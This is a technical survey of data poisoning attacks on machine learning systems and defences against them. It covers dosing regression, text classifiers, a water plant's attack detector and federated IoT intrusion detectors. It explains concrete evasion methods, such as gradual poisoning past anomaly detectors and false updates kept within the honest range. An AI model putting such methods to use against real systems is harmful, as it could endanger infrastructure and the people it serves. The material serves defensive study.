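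TRIM kept the mean squared error of ridge and LASSO models under the step-by-step attack within 1 per cent of its unpoisoned value on all three datasets (the third concerned loans). Older methods did much worse. Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight, left ridge regression on the house prices with an error 3.28 times as large as with no defence. RONI, the test that worked against dictionary attacks on SpamBayes, increased the error on that dataset by 18 per cent compared with no defence. RONI judges records one by one, and a single false patient record is harder to detect this way because it does far less damage than a 90,000-word email.

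TRIM has a guarantee that holds for any attack, provided the defender finds the best possible selection of records. Let $\alpha=p/n$ be the ratio of false records to honest ones. The resulting model's mean squared error on at least $(1-\alpha)n$ of the honest records is then at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the original training loss, or 1.25 times for $\alpha=0.2$. However, the algorithm may stop at a worse selection, and the defender has to tell it how many records are false, which in practice means guessing.

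Poisoning can be less harmful than these experiments suggest. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested a different attack on warfarin dosing, which raised the mean absolute error of several regression models by up to 31 per cent. A defence called iTrim reduced that increase to about a tenth.

### The damage no learner can avoid

TRIM worked well against attacks that were not designed to defeat it. A stricter test is what an attacker can do to any learner. Kearns and Li answered this in 1988 in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, which analysed an adversary with unlimited computing power who can see everything the learner has done so far. Each training example is honest with probability $1-b$, and with probability $b$ the adversary replaces it with anything he or she likes.

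The adversary can then force an error rate of at least $b/(1-b)$. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) restates the argument, which requires only two possible rules that disagree about one kind of input. For example, a model might be trained on 100 patient records, 20 of them false, to choose between "low dose" and "high dose". Of the 80 real patients, 20 carry a gene variant, and the model has to learn from the records which dose carriers need. The correct dose for carriers is low, so the 20 real carriers are labelled "low". The adversary invents 20 carriers labelled "high".

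The training data now contains 20 carriers with each label. If the truth had been "high", the adversary could have produced exactly the same data, so the learner can't determine from the records which label is correct. Whichever label it chooses for carriers, it will be wrong in one of the two cases, and its error rate will then be 25 per cent, because carriers make up 20 of the 80 honest patients. With 3 false records in 100, the same attack on a group of 3 among the 97 honest patients gives an error rate of 3.1 per cent. According to *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, this limit applies however many examples the learner collects, because the number of false ones grows in proportion.

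The result is about classification, so it doesn't directly give the size of a regression model's error in milligrams. It is also a worst case over possible data. The adversary needs a group of the right size whose correct label the learner can't find out in any other way, and a particular hospital's data may contain no such group.

The learner must also give one fixed answer for each input. A learner allowed to answer at random could toss a coin for every carrier and be right half the time. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) gives an algorithm whose error comes arbitrarily close to half the old limit, $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot b/(1-b)$, and states that no learner can do better. At a budget of 20 per cent, this is still an error of 12.5 per cent.

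The unavoidable damage from an attacker with 3 per cent of the data is only 3.1 per cent for an ideal learner, which picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training data and has an exactly right rule among its options. Practical training can suffer more, because it usually minimises a smoother quantity that is easier to compute. One badly misplaced example can then count as much as many ordinary ones, as in least squares.

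### Upper bounds for learners that remove outliers

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated an upper limit on the damage an attacker can do to classifiers that first remove outliers and then fit a linear boundary to the remaining data. Their filter finds the centre of each class and discards examples that lie too far from it, measured either as straight-line distance or only along the line joining the two centres.

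Their bound follows from a simple observation about the attacker's options. Let $D_c$ be $n$ clean examples, to which the attacker adds $\epsilon n$ false ones, and let $F$ be the set of examples that the filter lets through. For any model $\theta$, define

$$U(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}L(\theta;D_c)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

The first part of $U(\theta)$ is the model's average loss on clean data. The second is the loss the attacker would add by using the whole budget on copies of the single example where $\theta$ has the highest loss, which is the most that any permitted poison can add. Since training picks the model with the lowest total loss, the total after an attack can't exceed $U(\theta)$, whichever $\theta$ we choose. The loss on the clean examples is part of that total, so it can't exceed $U(\theta)$ either.

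To make the bound as tight as possible, the researchers alternated between finding the worst permitted example for the current model and adjusting the model to it. The examples they found also form an attack, and the damage it does shows how tight the bound is. The bound is approximate because it assumes that loss on the training data is close to loss on new data, and that the filter doesn't remove clean examples the model needs.

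The results depended heavily on the kind of data. Even with 30 false examples for every 100 clean ones, the bound certified error rates of at most 7 per cent on images of handwritten 1s and 7s and 10 per cent on images of dogs and fish. No attack the researchers tried on these images raised the error above 4 per cent. On IMDB film reviews, which the classifier had to sort into positive and negative, 3 false reviews per 100 raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent.

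The difference arises because the filter restricts false examples more for the digits than for the reviews. The two digits form well-separated groups, so a false example that passes the filter can't be very wrong. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of which are weak evidence of whether the reviewer liked the film. An attacker can combine such words in many ways and still keep a false review near the centre of a class.

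These results also assume that the filter uses the true centres of the classes, which no real defender has. When Steinhardt and colleagues had the filter estimate the centres from the poisoned data, 30 false examples per 100 raised the error on the digits from 1 to 40 per cent. The false examples pulled the estimated centre towards themselves, which also moved the region that the filter accepts. The digits and the animals remained safe with up to 5 false examples per 100. A developer can use the method to compare defences on datasets known to be clean, but not to certify a dataset that may already be poisoned.

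### Poison that passes the filter

A year later, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), the same three researchers, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, built attacks that get past realistic filters. They tested the attacks against five filters that detect outliers, all fitted to the poisoned data. With 3 false examples per 100, the attacks raised the error of a spam classifier trained on Enron emails from 3 to 24 per cent, and that of the IMDB classifier from 12 to 29 per cent. The older attacks they tried all failed against the same filters.

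One method was to put the false examples close together. A common filter measures how far each example is from its fifth-nearest neighbour and discards isolated ones. Six identical false emails pass this test because each has five neighbours at distance zero. Such filters are good at catching independent errors, such as a faulty measurement, but an attacker can coordinate false examples so that none is isolated.

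Another method needs less computation because it avoids the two-level calculation. The attacker picks a "decoy" model that fits the training data well but does badly on new data, then looks for false examples that make training produce this decoy. The attacker can also require the false examples to have a low loss under the decoy. After training, these examples look like normal data, so a defender who discards the examples with the highest loss will keep them.

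This is a reason to doubt TRIM, which relies on false records fitting the model badly. Koh and colleagues attacked linear classifiers and did not test TRIM on warfarin doses, so we don't know how well it would have worked there. But TRIM's results against attackers who didn't try to evade it are weak evidence of how it would perform against one who did.

Their attacker also had the considerable advantage of knowing the clean training data, the test data and the victim's whole procedure. The filters were automatic, and a person reading the false emails might have found them odd. Unlike the attacker in the SpamBayes experiments, this one could also label false examples as legitimate mail.

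### Whether deep networks are as easy to degrade

All the figures so far come from linear models. Deep networks make the attacker's calculation much harder, because their loss has many local minima and the exact formula for the slope no longer applies. Jagielski and colleagues note that an attacker has to approximate the slope numerically instead. Defenders can't rely on the upper bounds of Steinhardt and colleagues for such losses either, because an attacker might steer training into a poor local minimum that the bounds don't account for.

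Lu, Kamath and Yu studied such attacks in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) and *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). The question can't be settled for neural networks from results on linear models, and Cinà and colleagues still considered it open in 2022.

The linear results do apply in one common case, where developers take a finished network and train only a new final layer on their own data. That layer is a linear model. The experiment with dogs and fish worked this way, using features from an existing image network. With the realistic filter, 30 false examples per 100 raised the error from 1 to 22 per cent.

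### Large errors for a small group

An attacker who wants to go unnoticed can try to make a model fail on one group within the data rather than everywhere. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues proposed this attack in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020). Unlike a backdoor, it needs no trigger, because ordinary inputs from the group are enough to produce the mistake. *Fragile Giants* (2024) places it between availability attacks and targeted attacks, because the attacker doesn't know the exact inputs in advance but knows what kind of inputs they will be.

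An attack on a small group barely changes the model's average error rate. If the group makes up 2 per cent of patients and its error rate rises from 5 to 60 per cent, the overall rate rises by only 1.1 percentage points. A developer could easily mistake that for normal variation between training runs. Kearns and Li's adversary works in the same way, using every record it can falsify to target carriers and leaving everyone else's predictions unchanged.

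Trimming can also backfire for small groups. Suppose only 5 of the 80 honest patients carry the gene variant and need 20 mg, and an attacker adds 10 false carriers on 80 mg. Least squares now predicts 60 mg for carriers. The honest carriers are 40 mg away from this prediction and the false ones only 20 mg, so TRIM discards all 5 honest carriers and 5 of the false ones. The next fit predicts 80 mg for carriers, which is worse than having no defence. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers 70 of the 80 honest patients when there are 10 false records, because the 5 honest carriers are among the 10 patients it doesn't cover.

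Jagielski, Severi and colleagues prove that under some assumptions no defence against subpopulation attacks is possible. This is plausible, since when most records about a group are false, the training data gives no good reason to trust the few honest ones. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that some groups in Adult, a standard benchmark dataset, are much more susceptible than others, even to the strongest available attacks. A developer can measure test error separately for each group, but has to choose the groups first and needs enough trustworthy records from each.

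### How much data outsiders can reach

Many of these attacks need a large share of the training data. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared the shares researchers assume with what people who build AI systems report. Of the 16 poisoning papers that Cinà and colleagues had tabulated, 13 used attacks that altered 10 to 30 per cent of the training data, and the other 3 used attacks that altered more.

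Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners filled in an anonymous questionnaire, although 70 skipped some questions. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts, social media and online communities. About three quarters worked for companies headquartered in North America or Europe, and about half had models in production.

Grosse and colleagues asked respondents whether third parties could access their project's training data. Of the respondents, 71.6 per cent said it was not accessible at all, and 6.6 per cent said it was open to third parties. Respondents were also asked what fraction of the data came from public sources such as the internet, where a stranger might have altered it before collection. None of it did for 30.3 per cent of them, and less than a tenth did for 20.4 per cent. Grosse and colleagues estimate that at most 10.7 per cent of respondents got 10 to 30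 per cent of their data from public sources, and that at most 30.3 per cent got more. They conclude that many papers study a situation that is rare in practice.

The evidence for a gap in the middle is weaker than it looks, because the published questionnaire has no option between "10%-15%" and "25%-50%". A respondent with 20 per cent public data could not answer correctly. The survey also relies on respondents' knowledge of their own systems, and Grosse and colleagues accept that the real exposure may be higher.

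In another respect, the survey overstates how much of the data an attacker can control. Even when a developer takes three quarters of its data from the web, thousands of other people wrote most of that material, so a single attacker will usually control a much smaller share.

The objection therefore applies to the most dramatic warfarin results, which require a fifth of the records to be false. It applies less to the attacks on text, which need 3 false examples per 100. For the IMDB classifier, that is 750 reviews, which one person with enough accounts could write. Even the weaker attack on the warfarin model needs about 41 invented patients, and most of the organisations in the survey gave outsiders no way to add them.

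## An attack detector trained on a water plant's sensors

A water plant's training data come from sensors, and some of these are in unguarded places. An attacker who takes over a sensor can write to the training data of every model that learns from its readings, even though the plant doesn't let outsiders add records directly.

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) studies one such model, a neural network that raises an alarm when a plant's readings look wrong. An attacker might want to make a tank overflow by reporting a low water level while the tank is full. This would normally set off the alarm, so the attacker first sends the detector slightly false readings over a longer period, until the planned false level looks normal.

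### How the detector recognises normal readings

In an industrial control system, sensors send measurements such as water level and flow to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer that opens valves and starts pumps in response. The PLC passes the readings on to the control network, where a server stores them and the detector checks them.

The detector is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input into a shorter code and rebuild the input from that code. Because the code is too short to describe every possible input, training on normal operation favours parameters that capture regularities, such as the water level rising while the inlet valve is open. The network then rebuilds ordinary readings well but makes large errors on readings that break these regularities.

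Let $y_{k,j}$ be the reading of signal $j$ at time $k$, and $\hat{y}_{k,j}$ the network's reconstruction. The residual is the largest error on any one signal:

$$r_k=\max_j|\hat{y}_{k,j}-y_{k,j}|$$

The detector raises an alarm if every residual in a short stretch of time exceeds a threshold $\tau$, so a brief spike doesn't trigger one. Most of the tests used a threshold of 0.2 on signals scaled from −0.5 to 0.5, so a reading could be wrong by a fifth of its normal range without an alarm.

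Nobody labels the training data, so the attacker has no labels to falsify. Whatever the detector accepts counts as normal in the next round of training.

### The attacker and the retraining

A plant's normal behaviour changes over time, which engineers call concept drift. Kravchik and colleagues cite tests on two recordings made at different times in the same test plant. In those tests, drift made a detector trained on the older recording useless. Operators therefore retrain the detector on recent readings, much as organisations retrain spam filters on recent mail. Kravchik and colleagues assume that operators leave out any readings that raised an alarm.

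The rest of the threat model is as follows:

- Access: the attacker can send any values from one sensor or a few. The PLC and the detector receive the same false values, because the attacker can't enter the network between them.
- Knowledge: the attacker knows the sensors' past readings, the detector's parameters and the retraining schedule.
- Timing: the operator retrains periodically, at no stated interval. In the experiments, retraining followed every new sequence of false readings.
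- Goal: one planned attack should raise no alarm, and neither should the plant's normal readings.

An attacker who doesn't know the schedule can estimate the longest likely interval between retrainings and leave more time than that between false sequences.

This is a targeted attack with two extra conditions. Write $Y^a$ for the readings the attacker plans to send during the final attack, $P$ for the poison, $V$ for a set of normal readings, and $g$ for the quantity that the detector compares with its threshold. The attacker solves

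$$\min_{P}\ L\big(Y^a,\theta^{*}(P)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(P)\le\tau,\quad g(V)\le\tau$$

where $L$ is the reconstruction error and $\theta^{*}(P)$ are the parameters after training on the poison. The first condition means that the poison itself has to get past the detector, or the operator would leave it out of the training data.

### Why small steps pass

Interpolation is the simpler of the study's two methods. The attacker takes a sequence of readings partway between the normal signal and the planned attack and tests it on a copy of the detector. If the sequence raises an alarm, the attacker tries one closer to the normal signal. Otherwise, the attacker adds the sequence to the training data and, after the detector is retrained, tries one closer to the planned attack.

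Suppose a much simpler detector starts with an expected value of 0 and accepts any reading within 0.2 of the expected value. Each retraining moves the expected value halfway to the last accepted reading. An attacker who wants the detector to accept 0.5 first sends 0.2, and retraining moves the expected value to 0.1. The attacker can then send 0.3 and, after another retraining, 0.4. Retraining on 0.4 moves the expected value to 0.3, so the detector accepts 0.5. With a threshold of 0.1, the attacker would need eight false readings before 0.5 instead of three, because each one moves the expected value half as far and the expected value has to reach 0.4 instead of 0.3.

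An autoencoder is harder to poison because the same parameters reconstruct all the signals at all times. Too much poison causes alarms on normal readings, and the attacker then has to add clean sequences until the alarms stop. Its input windows also overlap in time, so each false reading has to fit with those before and after it. For a periodic signal, the attacker falsifies at least one whole cycle at a time.

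The second method uses gradients. The standard solution to the two-level problem requires inverting a matrix, and an autoencoder has too many parameters for that. Back-gradient optimisation avoids the inversion by running training in reverse. It undoes one parameter update at a time and adds up how a slight change to the poison would have changed each update. From the total, the attacker learns which small change to the poison would most reduce the detector's error on the planned attack. If the changed poison raises an alarm, the attacker goes back to the last version that passed and reduces the step size by a tenth.

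### Results on artificial signals and a miniature plant

Kravchik and colleagues first used sine waves to represent related quantities such as flow and level, and let the attacker falsify one of them. The training set had 20 cycles, and each poison sequence had two. They gave the attacker up to 300 rounds.

The gradient method made the detector accept a rise of up to 0.9 from the signal's lowest point, where the false values stay within the normal range. At the highest point, where any rise goes beyond that range, it made the detector accept a rise of 0.3 to 0.4. Interpolation usually did worse at both points. The network's final layer can't output more than 1, so no attack at the highest point could have exceeded 0.5.

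The largest attacks took between 2 and 123 poison sequences, depending on the settings. At two cycles each, 123 sequences make 246 cycles, which is 12 times the original training data and 92 per cent of the combined set. An attacker who has taken over a sensor can supply that much poison because they already control all its readings, so a larger attack mainly means waiting longer. The same share would be unrealistic for an attacker who had to invent patients to poison a dosing model.

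The more realistic tests used recordings from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a scaled-down plant with six treatment stages at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The dataset records 51 signals every second over seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. The researchers chose seven attacks that falsify the reading of a tank's level to make the tank overflow or run dry. They had no access to the plant, and the recordings show only the false levels during an attack, so they recreated the attacks by altering normal recordings.

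The table gives the number of poison sequences needed when the autoencoder read 2 or 30 time steps at once.

| Attack number and falsified level | Threshold | Interpolation, 2 steps | Interpolation, 30 steps | Gradient, 2 steps | Gradient, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: slow rise | 0.1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 7: dangerously high | 0.2 | 1 | 15 | 1 | 11 |
| 16: slow fall | 0.1 | 3 | failed | 1 | failed |
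| 31: low | 0.1 | 11 | 39 | failed | failed |
| 32: dangerously high | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 33: high | 0.2 | 2 | 19 | 1 | failed |
| 36: dangerously low | 0.2 | 1 | 32 | 1 | 9 |

With the tests of 10 and 20 time steps included, interpolation succeeded in 25 of 28 combinations and the gradient method in 20. The researchers think interpolation did better here because its larger steps suit real sensor readings, which are less closely related to each other than the artificial signals are.

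These success rates depend on a threshold set higher than necessary. Kravchik and colleagues found that it could be as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms anywhere in the SWaT data, but they tested four of the seven attacks in the table at 0.2. When they lowered it for attack 7, the attacker needed more poison, and below a certain point no poison worked. The detector would have been much harder to poison with a threshold of 0.05.

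### An earlier study with the opposite result

A year earlier, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, had concluded from the same plant's data that such detectors are robust. Poisoning could not get any of the ten attacks they tested past the detector at full size. Four passed when made smaller, but one of those would have gone undetected even without poisoning.

For the other three, adding two related signals to the two already in the model prevented the poisoning completely. This makes sense because, for the poisoning to work, the detector then has to accept a false water level together with true readings from the flow meter, valve and pump. But adding signals doesn't always prevent poisoning. The later study succeeded with attacks 33 and 36 on a detector that used the same four signals.

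Neither study isolates the reason for the difference. Kravchik and Shabtai took the false values directly from the recordings, and most lay far outside the range in the training data. In attack 32, the level reached 1.8 on a scale where the highest training reading was 1. The later study limited the change in any reading to the width of the normal range. It may be easier to make the detector accept a familiar value at the wrong moment than a value the plant has never produced. The tests with sine waves also fit this explanation.

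The size of the model mattered less. Both studies varied the number of layers and the code length, which mainly affected the detector's accuracy and had little effect on the poisoning. Kravchik and Shabtai suggested that having few parameters may help the detector resist poisoning, because an attacker can hardly change one without disturbing the reconstruction of normal readings.

### A network detector poisoned week by week

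The frog in that title comes from earlier work on computer networks. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) examines a detector that monitors an internet backbone for surges such as denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. It treats variation along the four main directions as normal and raises an alarm when there is too much variation outside them.

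The attacker controls one entry point to the network and adds junk traffic in irregular bursts along the route of the planned attack. The bursts make traffic on that route vary so much that one of PCA's main directions shifts towards the route. A later flood along the same route leaves a smaller remainder and may not raise an alarm.

On clean data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 entry points, the detector missed 4 per cent of attacks. After a week in which junk increased traffic on the poisoned links by an average of 10 per cent, it missed 24 per cent. In a slower version that Rubinstein and colleagues called "Boiling Frog", the attacker raised the traffic by 5 per cent each week for three weeks, and the detector missed half the attacks. The operator removed any anomalies the detector had found before retraining it each week, but the previous week's junk had already changed what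 counted as an anomaly.

The same group proposed a defence in *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009). PCA measures variation by variance, which, like least squares, is sensitive to a few extreme values. The defence instead uses the median absolute deviation, the median distance from the median. Suppose traffic on a link is one unit above its average in 50 intervals and one unit below in another 50. If an attacker adds 20 units to each of ten busier intervals, the variance rises from 1 to 41, while the median absolute deviation stays at 1.

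Moderate amounts of junk brought the original detector close to random guessing but had little effect on the new one. The new detector also worked almost as well as the old one when there was no poison. But this defence may not help a water plant much. The network attacker could add traffic but could not remove any or falsify the measurements, whereas an attacker who controls a sensor can falsify all its readings. The median protects against bad values only when they are a minority, and at a water plant they could be the majority.

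### What poisoning adds for someone who controls a sensor

An attacker who can falsify a level sensor can already make the PLC overflow a tank, so poisoning the detector is worth the trouble only if an alarm would give the staff time to stop the attack.

Some attackers have easier ways to avoid the alarm. Kravchik and colleagues describe earlier studies in which an attacker who could send one set of values to the PLC and another to the detector could hide most of the attacks in the SWaT data without poisoning. Sending different values requires access to the plant's internal network. Slow attacks may also need little poisoning. At a threshold of 0.2, attacks 3 and 16, which change the reported level by a millimetre a second, needed only one or two poison sequences because the detector hardly reacted to them even before poisoning. Poisoning is most useful to an attacker who controls only a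 few sensors, wants to make a large change and can wait.

The assumption that this attacker knows the detector's parameters is questionable, because the parameters are in the part of the plant that the attacker supposedly can't enter. Kravchik and colleagues reply that state-sponsored groups commonly attack industrial systems, so a very knowledgeable attacker is not unrealistic. Such a group might steal a copy of the detector from its supplier. But a group that can do this may well be able to get into the control network too, and would then have less need to poison the training data.

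The experiments replay recordings, so they also leave out the plant's reaction to the poison. Every false reading meant for the detector goes to the PLC too. If the reported level is a little too low, the PLC lets in a little more water, which changes other sensors' readings and might draw attention to the tank. The researchers say the natural next step is a test on a physical plant. They also accept that if the attack takes too long, natural drift may undo the poison or an operator may notice it.

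Kravchik and colleagues point out that back-up sensors protect against faults, but that an attacker can often compromise all of them because they share a location and a supplier.

### Limiting how far the detector can drift

Discarding old training data makes gradual poisoning much easier. Take a detector that accepts any reading within a distance $r$ of the average of its training data. It starts with 100 days of honest readings that average 0, and it retrains every day. The attacker always sends the highest value it will accept. If the operator keeps all the data, the average after $k$ days is

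$$r\left(\frac{1}{101}+\frac{1}{102}+\dots+\frac{1}{100+k}\right)\approx r\ln\frac{100+k}{100}$$

Moving it by $3r$ takes about 1,900 days. If the operator keeps only the latest 100 days, each false reading also pushes out an old one, and the same shift takes about 170 days. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives bounds on what an attacker can achieve against detectors that measure distance from the centre of past data. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the minimum number of poison samples an attacker would need against three other types of detector. An operator could use such estimates to judge whether staff would probably discover an attack before it succeeded.

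If a plant changes over time, its operator eventually has to retrain the detector on newer data. The operator can still keep one detector trained on a trusted period and compare each new version with it, as well as with last week's. Legitimate changes in the plant will also show up in this comparison, so someone has to decide whether a new pump or a change in the water explains the difference.

The operator can also test each new detector on a held-back reference set, like the "golden dataset" that Bursztein recommends for spam filters. The set has to include simulated attacks on the plant's important sensors, which the new detector should still catch. Normal readings alone won't be enough, because the attacker has designed the poison so that normal readings raise no alarm.

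A check based on physics doesn't depend on training data. If a tank has a floor area of 1.5 square metres and its level falls by a millimetre a second, it is losing 1.5 litres a second. Flow meters that show equal inflow and outflow would contradict that reading, so the attacker would have to falsify them too. Errors in the meters could hide a very slow shift in the reported level, but a large jump would stand out.

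Kravchik and colleagues tested some changes to the detector itself. Having it read longer stretches of time usually forced the attacker to use more poison. This lowered the detector's F1 score only slightly, from 0.846 at one time step to 0.824 at 40. The F1 score combines missed attacks and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. They also ran two detectors side by side, one reading 2 time steps and the other 22, and raised an alarm if either one did. For an attack of size 0.5 on the artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 poison sequences against the first detector alone, 5 against the second alone and 62 against the pair. The attack still succeeded against the pair, but it took much longer, which gives the staff more time to notice it.

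In the European Union, some operators' suppliers will have a legal duty to consider such measures. Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires the safeguards of high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attempts to manipulate the training data. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), this applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in the water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. For most systems already in use by then, it applies only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether a plant's attack detector is covered. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classes an AI pressure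 sensor for drinking water as high-risk, but not a system that only monitors an energy grid's networks for cyber threats. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm commentary, interprets the Commission's draft guidelines as excluding any system used solely for cybersecurity. A detector that looks for attackers by checking whether a tank is about to overflow could be classed as high-risk or as used solely for cybersecurity.

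## A shared model trained by thousands of household devices

The attacker at the water plant could supply most of a detector's training data by keeping control of a single sensor. When one model learns from a million homes, someone who breaks into one home's camera controls only a tiny part of the data. But household devices are easier to reach than a plant, and thousands of them may have the same flaw.

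Operators often train such models by federated learning. Google uses it to predict the next word on its Gboard keyboard, and Apple uses it for speech recognition in Siri, according to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021).

### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, often hundreds of them. In round $t$, with a current model $\theta^t$:

- the server picks $n$ of the $N$ devices at random and sends them the model;
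- each chosen device $k$ trains the model further on its own data, which gives new parameters $\theta_k$;
- the device sends back only the update $\Delta_k=\theta_k-\theta^t$;
- the server averages the updates and adds the result to the model.

$$\theta^{t+1}=\theta^t+\eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Delta_k$$

The number $\eta$ sets how far the server moves the model in each round. Suppose $\eta$ is 1, a parameter starts at 0.50, and training on three devices moves it to 0.52, 0.53 and 0.57. Their updates are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.07, which average 0.04, so the server moves the parameter to 0.54.

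The photos, messages or network traffic stay on the device, which is the main attraction for users who care about privacy. The server therefore can't look for false labels, count a device's examples or test them one by one, as RONI does with emails. In some systems the server can't read individual updates either, because the devices encrypt them, as in *SecureDyn-FL* (2026). Outsiders hold all the training data in federated learning on household devices, whereas most of the practitioners whom Grosse and colleagues surveyed said that outsiders had no access to theirs.

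### False inputs and altered software

An attacker may control only what a device observes, or may also control the software that trains the model. NIST counts only the first as data poisoning, and it gives the attacker less power. The device still trains correctly on the false data, so it can only send an update that some dataset could produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the function $\max(x,y)$ as an example. Its slope with respect to $x$ is always 0 or 1, whatever the data, but altered software can report a slope of 50.

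The difference between supplying false data and altering a device's software matters most when the attacker has few devices. Suppose an attacker controls 1,000 of a million devices, or 0.1 per cent. If the server samples 1,000 devices per round, it will pick one of the attacker's on average, and none in about 37 per cent of rounds. In a round with one attacker's device, suppose the 999 honest devices each return an update of 0.01 for some parameter. If false data make the attacker's device return −0.01, the average barely falls, from 0.01 to 0.00998. With altered software, the device can return −20, which makes the average −0.01001 and reverses the update to that parameter for everyone who uses the shared model.

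An attacker who controls the software also receives the current model whenever the server picks one of their devices. An attacker who controls only the inputs usually learns nothing about that model because, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues, the model that answers the user is a separate copy from the one being trained. But supplying false inputs requires less access, so an attacker can probably do it from more devices.

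### Malware traffic that a home router learns as normal

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker of this weaker kind in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*. IoT (Internet of Things) devices are everyday devices with a network connection, such as cameras, smart plugs and weather stations. The target was DÏoT, a system in which each home's router, called a security gateway, monitors the traffic of the home's devices. For each type of device, the gateways jointly train a neural network on normal sequences of data packets. A gateway raises an alarm when a device's traffic doesn't fit the model.

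The attacker wants the shared model to accept the traffic of Mirai, a family of malware that takes over household devices. The attacker controls one or more devices in some of the homes, but none of the gateways. Those devices send a little malware traffic alongside their normal traffic. If the gateway doesn't detect it, the gateway trains on the mixture, and the error spreads through the server to every other home. Nguyen and colleagues call this a backdoor, but it is closer to a targeted attack, because there is no separate trigger and the malware's traffic is itself the input that the attacker wants the model to misjudge.

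The traffic came from 46 real devices in a smart home and an office, plus recordings of five devices infected with Mirai, while the gateways were simulated. Nguyen and colleagues first measured how much malware traffic a device could mix in before the detector noticed. The limit was on average about 37 malicious samples for every 100 normal ones. (They call this ratio the "poisoned data rate", although 37 added to 100 is only 27 per cent of the total.)

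They then ran the attack on data from a weather station, with 100 gateways. When 20 of the gateways had a compromised device and the ratio was 35 to 100, the final model accepted all of the malware traffic. It still accepted all normal traffic too, so no household would have seen more false alarms. If every home has the same amount of normal traffic, the poison made up about 6.5 per cent of all training data. When 5 per cent of the gateways or fewer had a compromised device, the attack no longer succeeded completely at every ratio.

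An obvious defence is for the server to look for unusual updates. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version that sorts the gateways' models into two clusters by their distances from each other and discards the smaller cluster. With 25 of 100 gateways poisoned, the defence removed the poisoned models when the poisoning ratio was 30 to 100. It failed at 20 to 100, and after three rounds the shared model accepted all the malware traffic. The attacker therefore does better with less poison, as long as there is enough for the model to learn from.

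Another defence shrinks large updates to a fixed length and adds random noise to the averaged model. Even at the highest noise level, the attack succeeded completely after four rounds with a ratio of at least 20 to 100. The noise also lowered the share of normal traffic that the detector recognised to 94.2 per cent, so a household would probably get constant false alarms.

Both defences run on the server, which receives only models. The gateway has access to the traffic, and the attacker does not control it in this attack. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that gateways could filter their own training data or become more sensitive to small amounts of malicious traffic, but did not test either idea.

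### Averages that limit what one device can do

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the plain average. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared several of them on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, which they divided among 1,000 simulated devices. In the table, $m$ is the server's guess at the number of attackers in a round.

| Rule | What the server does | Accuracy without an attack |
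|---|---|---|
| Plain average | averages all updates | 86.6% |
| Norm bounding | shrinks every update above a set length, then averages | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | drops the $m$ highest and $m$ lowest values of each parameter, averages the rest | 86.6% |
| Median | takes the middle value of each parameter | 84.2% |
| Multi-Krum | picks a group of updates that lie close to their neighbours, averages them | 86.2% |
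| Krum | keeps the single update closest to its neighbours | 46.9% |

In the example with 1,000 devices, norm bounding with a limit of 0.02 turns the attacker's −20 into −0.02. The average is then 0.00997, so an attacker who alters the software achieves little more than one who only supplies false data. Trimming removes the −20 altogether. Krum did poorly because it is too strict. People's data differ, and Krum uses only one device's update per round, which discards almost all the information from the others.

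Attackers can respond by staying within the range of honest updates. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, describes one such attack, A Little Is Enough, which shifts each parameter by a small multiple of the honest devices' spread. Suppose five honest devices send updates of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 for one parameter. The median is 0.02. If two attackers also send 0, the median falls to 0.01, although 0 is not an outlier. The same shift in every round can add up to a large error. But two attackers among a thousand devices, rather than seven, would barely move the median.

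### How many devices an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that researchers routinely assume the attacker controls far too many devices. The attacks they reviewed assumed control of up to 25 per cent of devices, and some defences assumed up to 50 per cent. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach 25 per cent.

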